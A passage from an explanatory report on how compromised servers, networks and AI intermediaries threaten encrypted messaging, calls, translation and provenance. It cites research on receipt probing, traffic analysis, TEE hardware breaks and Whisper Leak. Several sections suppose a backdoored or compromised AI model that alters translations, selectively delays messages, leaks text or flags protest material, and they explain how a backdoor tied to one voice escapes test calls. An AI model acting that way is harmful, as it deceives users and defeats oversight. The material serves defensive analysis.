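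Larger probes could also use up a phone's data and battery. Through WhatsApp, the researchers made a target receive 13.3 gigabytes an hour and drained three phones' batteries by 14% to 18% in an hour, compared with less than 1% normally. Signal limited the rate of probes more strictly, and the test phone lost only 1%. Threema, a Swiss messenger, did not allow silent probes, which shows that encryption does not require this weakness.

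The grade is *shown on a deployed product*. Gegenhuber and colleagues reported the problem to Meta and Signal in September 2024. By August 2025, Meta had only passed the report on to its engineers, and Signal had not replied. The researchers suggested ignoring reactions to messages that don't exist, sending no receipts to strangers, and adding a random delay of a few seconds to receipts.

A compromised server could learn some of this without probing anyone, because it already carries the receipts for ordinary messages. With probes, it could watch many people continuously, and a simple program could turn the timings into a record of when each person sleeps and works. Even an outsider could easily find victims. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), by the same research group, showed that outsiders could find out which phone numbers had WhatsApp accounts, on a scale of billions.

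### Recognising a group by its traffic

The network AI of Alice's carrier can observe when data flows to her phone and how much, even though her messages are encrypted and the carrier doesn't run the chat server. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who exchanges bursts of messages late every night. Over time, an observer could infer the user's sleeping hours, social habits and perhaps closest friends.

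Alireza Bahramali, Amir Houmansadr and colleagues tested a stronger version of this attack in *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications* (2020). Their attacker wants to know who runs or reads a particular channel, such as one that a government dislikes. He joins the channel and notes the time and size of each message. He then looks for an internet connection with bursts of traffic that match in time and size. Encryption doesn't hide these bursts because an encrypted photo is still much larger than an encrypted line of text.

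With 15 minutes of Telegram traffic, the method identified the person behind a channel 94% of the time and wrongly matched one connection in a thousand. An hour of traffic reduced the false matches to one in 20,000. Those error rates are less impressive in a big city. If 100,000 people are online and one of them runs the channel, the attacker gets about

$$100{,}000\times0.001=100$$

false matches after 15 minutes and five after an hour. Five suspects are few enough for the police to investigate each one. The study is six years old and the apps have changed since, so the exact figures may not hold today. Dummy traffic and small random delays weaken the attack, but they use up data and slow the conversation.

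### Misleading a group with genuine messages

Alice, Bob and Carol are discussing the hospital's offer in an encrypted group chat. At 10:00 Alice writes that the hospital will apologise privately, and asks whether they should accept. Bob replies "Yes" at 10:01, but the server holds his reply. At 10:05 Alice adds that the hospital now also wants them to delete all their posts, and asks whether they still accept. The server delivers this to Carol but not to Bob, then releases Bob's "Yes". Alice and Carol now believe that Bob has agreed to delete the posts.

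Every message is genuine and every tag is valid. *Integrating Causality in Messaging Channels* (Chen and Fischlin, 2024) gives a similar two-person example, in which Alice asks whether to buy a stock and then whether to sell it, and a late "Yes" appears to answer the wrong question. Alice might notice the trick if the app shows when Bob wrote his reply. Bob could also prevent it by writing "Yes, accept the apology", since the server can't alter his words.

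Delays are hard to forbid because messengers have to work with phones that are switched off. In 2014 Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded the Signal Foundation, wrote that a basic premise of such systems is that any message can arrive hours or days late, or never (*Message order in group chat (attempt at summary)*). The receiving phone can't distinguish a deliberate delay from an ordinary one.

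The AI's main difficulty is telling which message is the "Yes", because it can't read them. It could learn this from a group member's phone, or guess from the timing and length. More crudely, if it knows the group will vote at noon, it can hold all of Carol's messages for an hour without reading any of them, and the others may take her silence for consent. Selective delay by a compromised AI on a chat server is *argued only*.

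In *End-to-End Encrypted Applications with Strong Consistency Under Byzantine Actors*, Popescu, Caspin and colleagues propose SCUBA, a design that would help expose such tampering. Each phone attaches a short fingerprint of the message history it should share with the recipient. If the server has dropped or reordered something, the fingerprints differ, and users can prove the server's fault to outsiders. On 16 ordinary machines, the test server delivered up to 800,000 messages a second. The design assumes that the server's operator fears being caught, and it doesn't cover a server that cuts two people off from each other completely.

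An attacker who belongs to a group chat can send different versions of a message to different members without a warning appearing on their screens. *Send and Pretend* (Gegenhuber, Grefner and colleagues, 2026) showed this on WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema. For instance, the attacker can give Bob a different meeting time from the rest of the group and send Carol nothing.

Polls are especially vulnerable. Signal and Threema record a vote as the number of the chosen option, and iMessage records it as the option's identifier. If the attacker swaps the options in Bob's copy, everyone else's phone shows his vote for "retreat" as a vote for "attack". WhatsApp ties each vote to the option's text, but the attacker can still reverse the question in his copy.

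The researchers tested only their own accounts, so this is *shown on a deployed product*. They told the companies in February 2026. By late July, WhatsApp and Threema planned to fix particular faults, but none of the four had announced a change that would guarantee that everyone sees the same conversation. MLS alone would not guarantee this either. It ensures that members agree on who is in the group and which keys they use, but leaves each app to keep the messages consistent. An AI assistant invited into a group would have the access required for this attack.

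### Where the encryption is missing

Much everyday communication has no end-to-end encryption at all:

| Communication | End-to-end encrypted? |
|---|---|
| Signal and WhatsApp chats and calls | Yes, by default |
| iMessage | Yes, between Apple devices |
| Messenger | Yes, by default for personal chats |
| Telegram | Only in one-to-one "secret chats", which the user must start |
| RCS between iPhone and Android | In beta since May 2026, with supported carriers |
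| SMS and ordinary phone calls | No |
| E-mail | Usually not |
| Public posts | No, since anyone may read them |

*On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) points out the limits of end-to-end encryption on Telegram, which many people think of as a secure messenger. To encrypt e-mail end to end, both sides need either added encryption tools such as PGP or S/MIME, which *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) describes, or an encrypted mail provider, and few people use these. Cloud backups are another gap, because the company that stores a copy of an encrypted chat may be able to read it unless the user has turned on extra protection.

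Salt Typhoon's break-in at American carriers made these gaps an official concern. It affected about 150 senior officials, according to The Record's *CISA urges senior government officials to lock down mobile devices*. On December 18, 2024, CISA (2024) told senior officials and politicians to assume that all communications between mobile devices and internet services were at risk of "interception or manipulation", and to use end-to-end encryption consistently. The guidance recommended "Signal or similar apps", TechTarget reports. The FBI had long criticised such encryption for hiding criminals from the police, so this was a notable change of tone for the US government. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) also advises readers to consider how much metadata an app collects.

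Texts between iPhones and Android phones were a particular problem at the time because they had no end-to-end encryption. These texts now often use RCS, the successor to SMS. Android Authority (2026) reported that Apple began testing encrypted RCS with Android phones in February 2026. The beta opened to ordinary users on May 11, according to Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026). It requires iOS 26.5 on the iPhone, the latest Google Messages on the Android phone and a carrier that supports it. Encryption is on by default, and a lock icon shows when it is active.

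Infosecurity Magazine's *End‑to‑End Encrypted RCS Messaging Arrives Across iPhone and Android* notes that the availability of encrypted RCS depends on the carrier. A compromised network AI might therefore try to disrupt encrypted RCS so that phones fall back to SMS, which the carrier could read. This attack is *argued only*. Users could detect it by the missing lock icon, but only if they looked for it before sending something private.

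## Does encryption still protect messages that an AI assistant reads?

To translate or summarise a message, an AI assistant needs the text that end-to-end encryption hides from everyone except Alice and Bob. If the assistant runs on Bob's phone, the text can stay there. If it runs on a company's server, the phone has to send the text there, and Bob's privacy then depends on who controls the server.

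### Why a carrier can't translate an end-to-end encrypted call

T-Mobile's translator runs in the carrier's network. If Alice's and Bob's phones held the only keys to their call, the translator would receive what looked like random noise. The carrier could give the translator its own keys, but the call would then consist of two encrypted connections with readable speech in between. A chat server that hands out false keys creates the same arrangement, except that the callers requested the translation.

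In theory, an AI assistant could process messages without decrypting them by using *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on encrypted data and return an encrypted result. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from Zama, a company that develops the technique, that running an average-sized language model this way would cost about $5,000 per word.

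Translation on the phone avoids the problem, because the phone decrypts Alice's speech before translating it. Apple's iOS 26 offers this for FaceTime calls, which are end-to-end encrypted. A carrier that wants to serve every phone, including old ones, can't rely on this method.

### Phone, sealed hardware or ordinary server

When a user taps "Translate" on a message, WhatsApp translates it on the phone with a downloaded language pack. Meta's *Introducing Message Translations on WhatsApp* (2025) says WhatsApp cannot see the translation. On iPhones, the app uses Apple's translation software and the user can still open the original message, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta is testing automatic message translations on iOS*.

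Phones can run only fairly small models, and cheaper phones can run less. For heavier work, Apple and WhatsApp use a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. For its version, Private Cloud Compute, Apple builds the servers itself, stores nothing on them long-term and sends each request to a different, randomly chosen machine, according to a January 2025 post by Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green on his blog, *Cryptography Engineering*. WhatsApp's version, Private Processing, can summarise a user's unread messages. The phone encrypts the request with a temporary key that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can access, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025).

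WhatsApp also has an assistant without this protection. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* explains that if someone in a chat asks "@Meta AI" a question, that part of the conversation is not end-to-end encrypted, and Meta may use it for training.

| Where the AI runs | What a compromised server can do | What a compromised model can do |
|---|---|---|
| On Bob's phone | Nothing, because the text never reaches it | Give Bob a false translation or summary |
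| In a TEE | Drop or delay requests and observe their size and timing, but read the text only by breaking the TEE | Give Bob a false translation or summary |
| On an ordinary server | Read, copy and change everything Bob sends to the assistant and everything it returns | Give Bob a false translation or summary |

The last column is the same in every row because none of these arrangements checks whether the model's output is true. A compromised model could also leak the text if the surrounding software let it send data out, as Copilot's did in the EchoLeak attack. Running the assistant on the phone is safest, although Bob still has to trust whoever writes the app and its updates.

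### How a phone checks a server it cannot see

Before Bob's phone sends anything to a TEE, it needs evidence that the machine at the other end really is one. *Remote attestation* provides this. The details vary by manufacturer, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, and Meta describe broadly the same procedure:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each processor. The processor derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key.
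2. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. Bob's phone connects, and the TEE sends a signed report containing the fingerprint, the version of the processor's internal software and a key for this connection.
4. The phone checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer.
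5. The phone looks up the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. For WhatsApp, an outside company keeps this log.
6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts Bob's messages so that only this TEE can decrypt them.

The public log makes it hard to attack one person secretly. Suppose a dishonest employee wanted to send Bob's requests to a version of the software that copied them. That version's fingerprint would be missing from the log, so Bob's phone would not connect. If the employee added the fingerprint to the log, outside researchers could find it. The same check would have caught the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt if the fingerprint covered the prompt as well as the program.

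### A genuine server with a dishonest model

Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the model is free of backdoors. A translation model with a backdoor has a fingerprint like any other model. If the company approves the model without knowing about the backdoor, every phone's check will succeed and Bob will receive altered translations.

The secrecy of a TEE can make such a fault harder to find. On an ordinary server, engineers could compare a sample of translations with the originals. In a TEE they can't see either, so they have to find the backdoor by testing the model beforehand or waiting for complaints. Anyone with the model's files can search them with a tool such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which is a good reason for companies to publish the files. According to Green, Apple promised to publish the software images that its servers run, but not all the source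 code.

Attestation also does nothing about instructions hidden in the messages themselves, which the model may follow inside a TEE just as it would elsewhere.

### Breaking the hardware for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs. All three use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between a server's memory modules and their slots.

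The attacks exploit a shortcut in how current server processors encrypt their memory. If $K$ is the key, $a$ the address and $d$ the data, the processor stores

$$c=E_K(a,d)$$

The same data at the same address always gives the same $c$ until the key changes. An attacker who sees $c$ can't decrypt it, but can recognise it when it appears again. Intel's older consumer chips varied the result with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that Intel dropped this protection to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

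Chuang and colleagues used the weakness to steal the key that signs attestation reports. To sign a report, the processor repeatedly looks up entries in a table, choosing each one according to a few digits of a secret number. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted and watched which ones the processor fetched while producing a single signature. This revealed the secret number, from which they could compute the signing key.

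With the stolen key, an attacker can sign a report for any computer, including one with no TEE. A phone that relied on such a report would send its messages to a machine where the attacker could read everything. Chuang and colleagues also ran AI software without protection on one computer while presenting a valid Nvidia attestation from another.

Battering RAM's interposer instead makes two addresses point to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker read and write data that the processor should protect. WireTap, an earlier attack by the TEE.fail team, stole an Intel signing key from servers with an older type of memory. The table also includes BadFuse, a 2026 attack that needs no interposer.

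| Attack | Published | Access needed | Equipment | Processors attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, older memory |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Physical | About $1,000 | Intel, older memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, current memory |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | Administrator control and the ability to replace firmware | None | AMD EPYC Milan |

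Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

Intel replied that its memory encryption was not designed to stop attackers with physical access, and that it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said an optional mode on some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the position for the third attack. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD also considers such attacks out of scope, and that Intel told them an update cannot repair the encryption in current processors.

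The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company and trusts its physical security. It is less reassuring for a messaging app, because the TEE is meant to protect users without requiring them to trust the data centre's owner. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible sources of access, and says the attack leaves no trace.

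Sakurai proposes that organisations issue a certificate for each processor they own, so that a phone can check who runs the machine as well as what is inside it. The check took about five milliseconds in tests. It would expose an outsider who ran a tampered server at home and pretended it belonged to Meta, but it would not stop one of Meta's own technicians. Sakurai explicitly leaves insider attacks out of scope.

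BadFuse removes the need for physical access, at least on one generation of processors. AMD designed its signing keys so that a server with old, faulty firmware could not pretend to be up to date. The processor starts from a root secret $s_{255}$ and repeatedly applies a function $H$ that, like the one behind chat apps' message keys, nobody can reverse in practice:

$$s_{i-1}=H(s_i)$$

Newer firmware receives a value from earlier in this chain. Old firmware can't compute that value from its own, but anyone who has the root secret can compute every value. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, loaded old firmware on an EPYC Milan server, used a known flaw to run their own code and extracted the root secret. AMD had blocked reading of the fuses that store the secret but had not properly blocked writing to them. The researchers could then forge reports for any firmware version.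 They reported the two halves of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and have not shown that it works on later processors.

These attacks on TEE hardware count as *shown on a deployed product* because the processors are in commercial use. Nobody has publicly used one to read messages from WhatsApp's or Apple's assistant, so that threat remains *argued only*. The three interposer attacks were tested on Intel and AMD machines, while Apple's servers use Apple's own chips. Even where the attacks work, an intruder must tamper with particular machines, whereas on an ordinary server a stolen administrator password may be enough.

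### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone who can't open the TEE or decrypt the connection can still observe the traffic. *Whisper Leak* (2025), by Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft, showed that the encrypted traffic can reveal what a person is asking a chatbot about.

Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces while the model is still writing. An observer can see the size and timing of each encrypted piece, as with messaging apps. McDonald and Bar Or asked chatbots about the legality of money laundering in 100 different ways, mixed these questions with thousands of unrelated ones, and trained a classifier to pick out the money laundering questions using only the sizes and timings. They tested 28 language models from major companies.

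The researchers then estimated how well the method would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the chosen subject. For many of the models, the classifier found 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. A carrier that watched a million conversations, 100 of them about that subject, would therefore flag 5 to 20 of the 100 and no others. This false-alarm rate is much lower than that of the older attack on Telegram channels, but the attacker has to choose the subject in advance and learns nothing else about the conversations.

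The grade is *shown on a deployed product*. By the time Microsoft announced the attack in November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself had introduced protections, such as adding filler text of random length to each piece. The researchers tested three kinds of defence. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. An assistant that runs entirely on the phone produces no such traffic.

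### Can an app with an AI assistant still call itself end-to-end encrypted?

Knodel and colleagues, a group of cryptographers, AI researchers and lawyers at New York University and Cornell, make four recommendations:

- *Training*: companies should not use end-to-end encrypted messages to train a model that other people can query. Models sometimes repeat their training text, so the group compares such a model to a bundle of private messages that strangers can question.
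- *Processing*: the assistant should run on the user's device wherever possible. If it runs elsewhere, nobody outside the conversation should be able to see or use the messages without breaking encryption, and the company should use them only to answer that user's request.
- *Disclosure*: a company should not claim without qualification that its app is end-to-end encrypted if outsiders use message content by default in any conversation. An asterisk and a footnote are not enough.
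- *Consent*: AI features should generally stay off until the user turns them on.

A TEE does not count as end-to-end encryption by this standard, because it relies on the hardware having no exploitable flaws. The group applied its rules to Apple Intelligence as it stood in March 2025. The features that ran on the phone passed the processing test, but those that used Private Cloud Compute did not. The group also objected to Apple turning the features on by default, starting with iOS 18.3.

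Providers argue that TEEs already work with large models, and that users who want summaries will get them somewhere, perhaps by pasting a private chat into an ordinary chatbot whose operator can read it. Some of the group's members accept part of this argument. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, calls TEEs a significant improvement over processing readable text on a server. But Knodel and colleagues reject the comparison with pasting, because a person who pastes a chat makes a deliberate choice once, while a built-in button that the messaging company encourages people to use makes the same disclosure routine for millions.

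Green praised the paper but said he did not agree with every conclusion, and he did not list the ones he disputed. He defines encryption more narrowly than the paper does, as a guarantee of secure delivery that does not cover what the recipient's phone does afterwards. An app that delivered Alice's message securely and then uploaded the text from Bob's phone would, he says, still be using end-to-end encryption "in the dullest technical sense", though it might break the company's promise to its users. He calls Apple's system a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" but much better than a server that employees can log in to.

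Both sides agree that a TEE is weaker than encryption and stronger than an ordinary server. They differ mainly over what the label "end-to-end encrypted" should cover. The label matters most to people at serious risk. A journalist's source who sees it may reasonably assume that no server ever receives the text.

Consent is harder in a group, because one member can turn on an assistant that processes another member's messages without asking them. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets people block some AI features for a whole chat. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) advises people to check with their contacts that nobody has invited a bot into a sensitive conversation.

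### Assistants built into the operating system

The maker of a messaging app can decide what its own assistant may read, but has less control over the operating system underneath. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, made this argument at the South by Southwest festival in March 2025. She described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, adds the date to the calendar and messages the user's friends. To do this, it needs access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messaging app. She argued that such an agent breaks down the barrier between apps and the operating system, and that it would probably send much of the data to a remote server. Signal's encryption would still work, but it would no longer keep the messages private.

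Operating systems have always been able to read what they display on the screen. An AI agent does this routinely, may keep what it reads, and can receive instructions from a stranger's message. Message privacy therefore depends heavily on whether an app can refuse access, and Microsoft's Recall was an early test of this.

Microsoft's Recall, announced in May 2024, takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI to make the screenshots searchable. In the version that researchers examined, Recall stored the extracted text in a database that other software on the computer could easily read. After heavy criticism, Microsoft postponed the release and changed the design. Recall now stays off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts the screenshots, processes them in an isolated environment and requires the user's face, fingerprint or PIN before showing them. It is also designed to leave out passwords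 and card numbers, and users can uninstall Recall. Microsoft began the general release in April 2025.

Signal did not think this was enough. In May 2025 it turned on a setting in its Windows 11 app that marks the window as copyright-protected, as film streaming services do, so that Recall captures only a blank space. Signal said it had to misuse this feature because Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to keep their content out of Recall. The setting can stop screen readers for blind users from working, so users can turn it off.

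The block protects only what appears in Signal's window. If Bob turns it off, or copies a message into another program, Recall can save Alice's words on his computer. They could stay there after the original has disappeared from the chat, and Alice would see no sign of this on her phone.

### Scanning messages on the phone

Governments have also proposed *client-side scanning*, in which software on the phone checks messages before encryption or after decryption and reports anything that looks illegal. The main target is child sexual abuse material. To find images that the police already know, the software can compare each image's fingerprint with a list of known fingerprints. To find new images, or adults grooming children in conversation, it needs an AI model that can interpret private messages.

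Supporters of scanning argue that encryption prevents companies from detecting abuse on their servers, as many do on unencrypted services, and so leaves some children without help. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who had earlier proposed silently adding investigators to chats, wrote in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that they saw no reason why scanning on devices could not be done safely in many situations. Apple had designed such a system in 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud. It would have alerted a human reviewer only after about 30 matches. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

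Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson and Ross Anderson, set out the objections in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). A scanner built to find abuse images can search for anything else if someone changes its list of targets, and users can't inspect that list because its contents are illegal. Criminals can alter images to avoid a match, and an attacker can send an innocent person a harmless picture that triggers a match. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders had produced different images with the same fingerprint.

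False alarms are a further difficulty for AI classifiers. Suppose people send a billion messages a day, 1,000 of them are illegal, and the classifier finds every one but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The share of flagged messages that are really illegal is then

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.1\%$$

These figures are invented, but any system that searches a huge number of messages for something rare has this problem. Requiring many matches before a report, as Apple planned, reduces the problem for known images but would help less with a single conversation.

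A compromised scanner would be an unusually powerful AI intermediary because it could read the decrypted messages on every phone and would have a built-in way to report them. Someone who poisoned its training data could make it flag a protest leaflet, and neither Alice nor Bob would see the report. This attack is *argued only*. Green expects similar pressure on general assistants. He writes that once a capable agent has access to everything on a phone, what matters is who may question it, and that a government might want to ask it whether the owner is cheating on their taxes.

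The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that would have let authorities order scanning of messages, including on encrypted services. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position in November 2025, but asked the Commission to consider within three years whether it was needed. Scanning of encrypted chats could therefore become compulsory only if both the Parliament and the governments changed their positions. A separate, temporary exemption from EU privacy rules let companies scan voluntarily and was due to expire on April 3, 2026.

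## What protects communications where encryption cannot?

Encryption can hide a message and reveal tampering, but it can't prove that a network is entitled to the addresses it announces, that a caller owns the number on the screen, or that a translation is faithful. Other defences address these problems, mostly by letting someone check the result without relying on the system that produced it.

### Signed routes

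Pakistan Telecom could attract YouTube's traffic in 2008 because BGP announcements carried no proof. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) supplies part of that proof. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) explains that it ties blocks of addresses to cryptographic keys. The holder of a block signs a record that names the network allowed to announce it and the smallest block that network may announce. Other networks' routers compare each announcement with these records:

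- If the network and the block size match a record, the route is *valid*.
- If a record covers the addresses but the network or the size is wrong, the route is *invalid*, and a network that checks will normally drop it.
- If there is no record, the router accepts the route as it would have done before RPKI.

In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide had valid signatures, about six percentage points more than a year earlier, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). But a signature helps only where other networks check it. *Beyond Origin Validation* (Luciani, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection. Even so, the network-monitoring company Kentik found that when a route is judged invalid, its spread falls by half to two thirds.

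*Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) examines how a network that rejects false routes can still have its traffic hijacked when a neighbour accepts them. Suppose Alice's carrier rejects a false route to a small block of the chat company's addresses but keeps the genuine route to the larger block that contains it. If the genuine route passes through a neighbour that accepted the false one, the neighbour will send her traffic for the small block to the attacker, even though her carrier's routing table looks correct.

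RPKI also checks only the network at the end of the path, which an attacker can forge. In August 2022, someone announced Amazon addresses used by the Celer cryptocurrency service and listed an Amazon network as the origin. The route passed validation, and the attacker stole about $235,000, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). A newer record, ASPA, lets a network sign a list of its providers so routers can reject many forged paths. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) put its use at about 0.5% of networks, and Ipregistry reports that it had reached 2.54% by July.

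An intruder who gains control of a network's RPKI records can use them to disrupt that network. In January 2024 someone logged in to Orange España's registry account with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its signed records, which made many of its routes invalid. Other networks dropped those routes, causing an outage. Kentik (2025) calls it the first use of route validation to deny service. An AI agent with permission to edit these records could do the same, so a carrier should protect them with an approval gate like the one described earlier for network agents. RPKI does not protect against the false UpdateLocation messages that SilentAir used to divert texts, because those messages are part of the telephone system.

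### Signed callers

For telephone calls, the United States uses a system called STIR/SHAKEN. In FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the US telecoms regulator describes how it works:

1. The carrier that puts Alice's call onto the network signs her number and adds a grade. An A means that the carrier knows its customer and has verified her right to the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number. A C usually means that it has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad.
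2. The signature travels with the call.
3. Bob's carrier verifies it and can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The figure comes from customers of TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, and is up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). Many of the missing signatures are lost on the way. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call loses its signature when it crosses an older network, as Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains.

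The grades carry some information, since robocalls made up 1.6% of A-grade calls in TransNexus' August data and 7.8% of C-grade calls. But an A is only a claim by a carrier that earns money from the call. Among the ten carriers whose signed traffic contained the highest share of robocalls, 71% of calls had an A. The FCC also cites an analysis by American bankers of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of well-known companies. More than half had an A or a B.

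In the best-known failure, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestation to 3,978 robocalls that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024. The FCC (2025) told Congress that the displayed number belonged to someone other than Lingo's customer. In May 2026, the FCC proposed stricter rules on when a carrier may give A-level attestation.

Even a correct A-level attestation covers only the caller's number, not what is said. A compromised AI translator could therefore change every sentence of a call and the signature would still be valid.

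### Signed photographs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard attaches a signed history to a photo, video or sound recording. A camera computes a fingerprint of the image, adds details such as the camera model, and signs the record. Editing software can add its own signed entries. If someone changes the image without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

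IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony as members of C2PA's steering committee, and C2PA announced that TikTok joined in July 2026. But when IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, analysed 6,845 images, it found a C2PA record on only 15, or 0.22% (IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026)). Because so few images are signed, a missing record is not evidence of forgery, and the system can hardly have changed what people believe.

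Most large social platforms remove these records when they compress an upload, which is one reason viewers seldom see them, according to *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, a guide by the marketing company Make Influence. A platform may read the record first and show its own label, but viewers have to trust that label because they can't check the signature. Platforms also label images inconsistently. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as machine-made, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those images carried a different, unsigned kind of label in their files. The C2PA standard also allows an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the record, but this works only if the watermark survives and someone looks it up.

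A valid signature can also misidentify an image's origin. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode on a Nikon Z6 III could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon revoked all the certificates and had not restored the service by early 2026, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* (2026).

A photo with a valid signature can still carry a false caption. Suppose Alice photographs an empty hospital ward at three in the morning and posts it as proof that nobody works there at noon. The camera's signature is genuine, but it may not expose her because, according to SoftwareSeni, most cameras that sign photos don't include a verified time. Even if her photo and caption were both accurate, a ranking system could place the post where nobody would see it.

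### A second translator

A signature can prove that Carmen heard exactly what the translator produced, but not that the translation was right. A translation is supposed to differ from the original, so someone has to check it by comparing the meanings.

A second translation system could independently translate the nurse's speech into Spanish. Software would then compare the details that matter most, such as numbers, dates, names and negations. Comparing whole sentences would raise constant false alarms, since two uncompromised systems produce different wording. The second system must work from the original audio, because the first system's transcript would already be missing the "not".

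The value of this check depends on how often both systems make the same mistake. Suppose each gets a particular detail wrong once in 1,000 calls. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of calls. If both are built on the same model, they may be wrong together once in 1,000 calls, and the comparison will find nothing. A backdoor planted in a base model can survive further training, as Hu and colleagues showed, so two products with different names may contain the same one. Different models can also share a fault if they learned from the same poisoned web pages. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Carriers that don't name their suppliers, as T-Mobile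 does not, make it impossible for customers to choose a second translator that is truly separate.

*Back-translation* is simpler to use. A second system turns the Spanish that Carmen hears back into English and plays it to the nurse, who hears "Take your blood thinner tonight" and corrects it. This catches faults in the recogniser as well as in the translation, because the nurse compares the result with what she meant to say. The second system should take the sound from Carmen's phone, or a compromised network could send it a correct version and send Carmen a false one. Back-translation also lengthens every pause, so it suits a few critical sentences better than a whole conversation.

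The phones, rather than the carrier, could store the original audio in encrypted form for a few days to preserve evidence of a false translation, though many countries require everyone on the call to agree to a recording. T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom have announced none of these checks for their translation services.

People can protect bank details without any new technology. If Bob hears a new account number on a call, he can hang up and ring the company on a number from an old invoice. If the calls are translated, he should also ask for the account number in writing through an encrypted app, because the same translator could replace it again. A text message through the same carrier is a poor second channel. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. This check would expose many substituted accounts, but not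 one opened under a similar name.

### What test calls can find

A carrier can audit its translator by making test calls and having bilingual staff compare both sides. If the translator alters a share $p$ of calls at random, the chance that $n$ checked calls include at least one altered call is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For one altered call in 10,000, this gives:

| Calls checked | Chance of finding at least one |
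|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the checkers notice every change. Thirty thousand calls are a lot for human staff to check, but a carrier could use an independent translator to select the suspicious ones for them.

Test calls by other people cannot detect a backdoor that only one person's voice activates. For those callers $p$ is zero, so the formula gives $1-1^n=0$ for any number of calls. A million clean test calls would therefore be strong evidence against random tampering but no evidence that the translator renders a particular politician's words faithfully.

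Randomly sampling real calls, with the callers' consent, is unlikely to detect an attack on one person. Suppose the target makes ten of the ten million calls that a service translates in a day. A random sample of 30,000 has only about a 3% chance of including even one of them, and the attacker may not have altered that call. The target has a much better chance of detecting the attack by checking her own calls. If the translator alters one in ten of them, checking 30 has about a 96% chance of finding a change.

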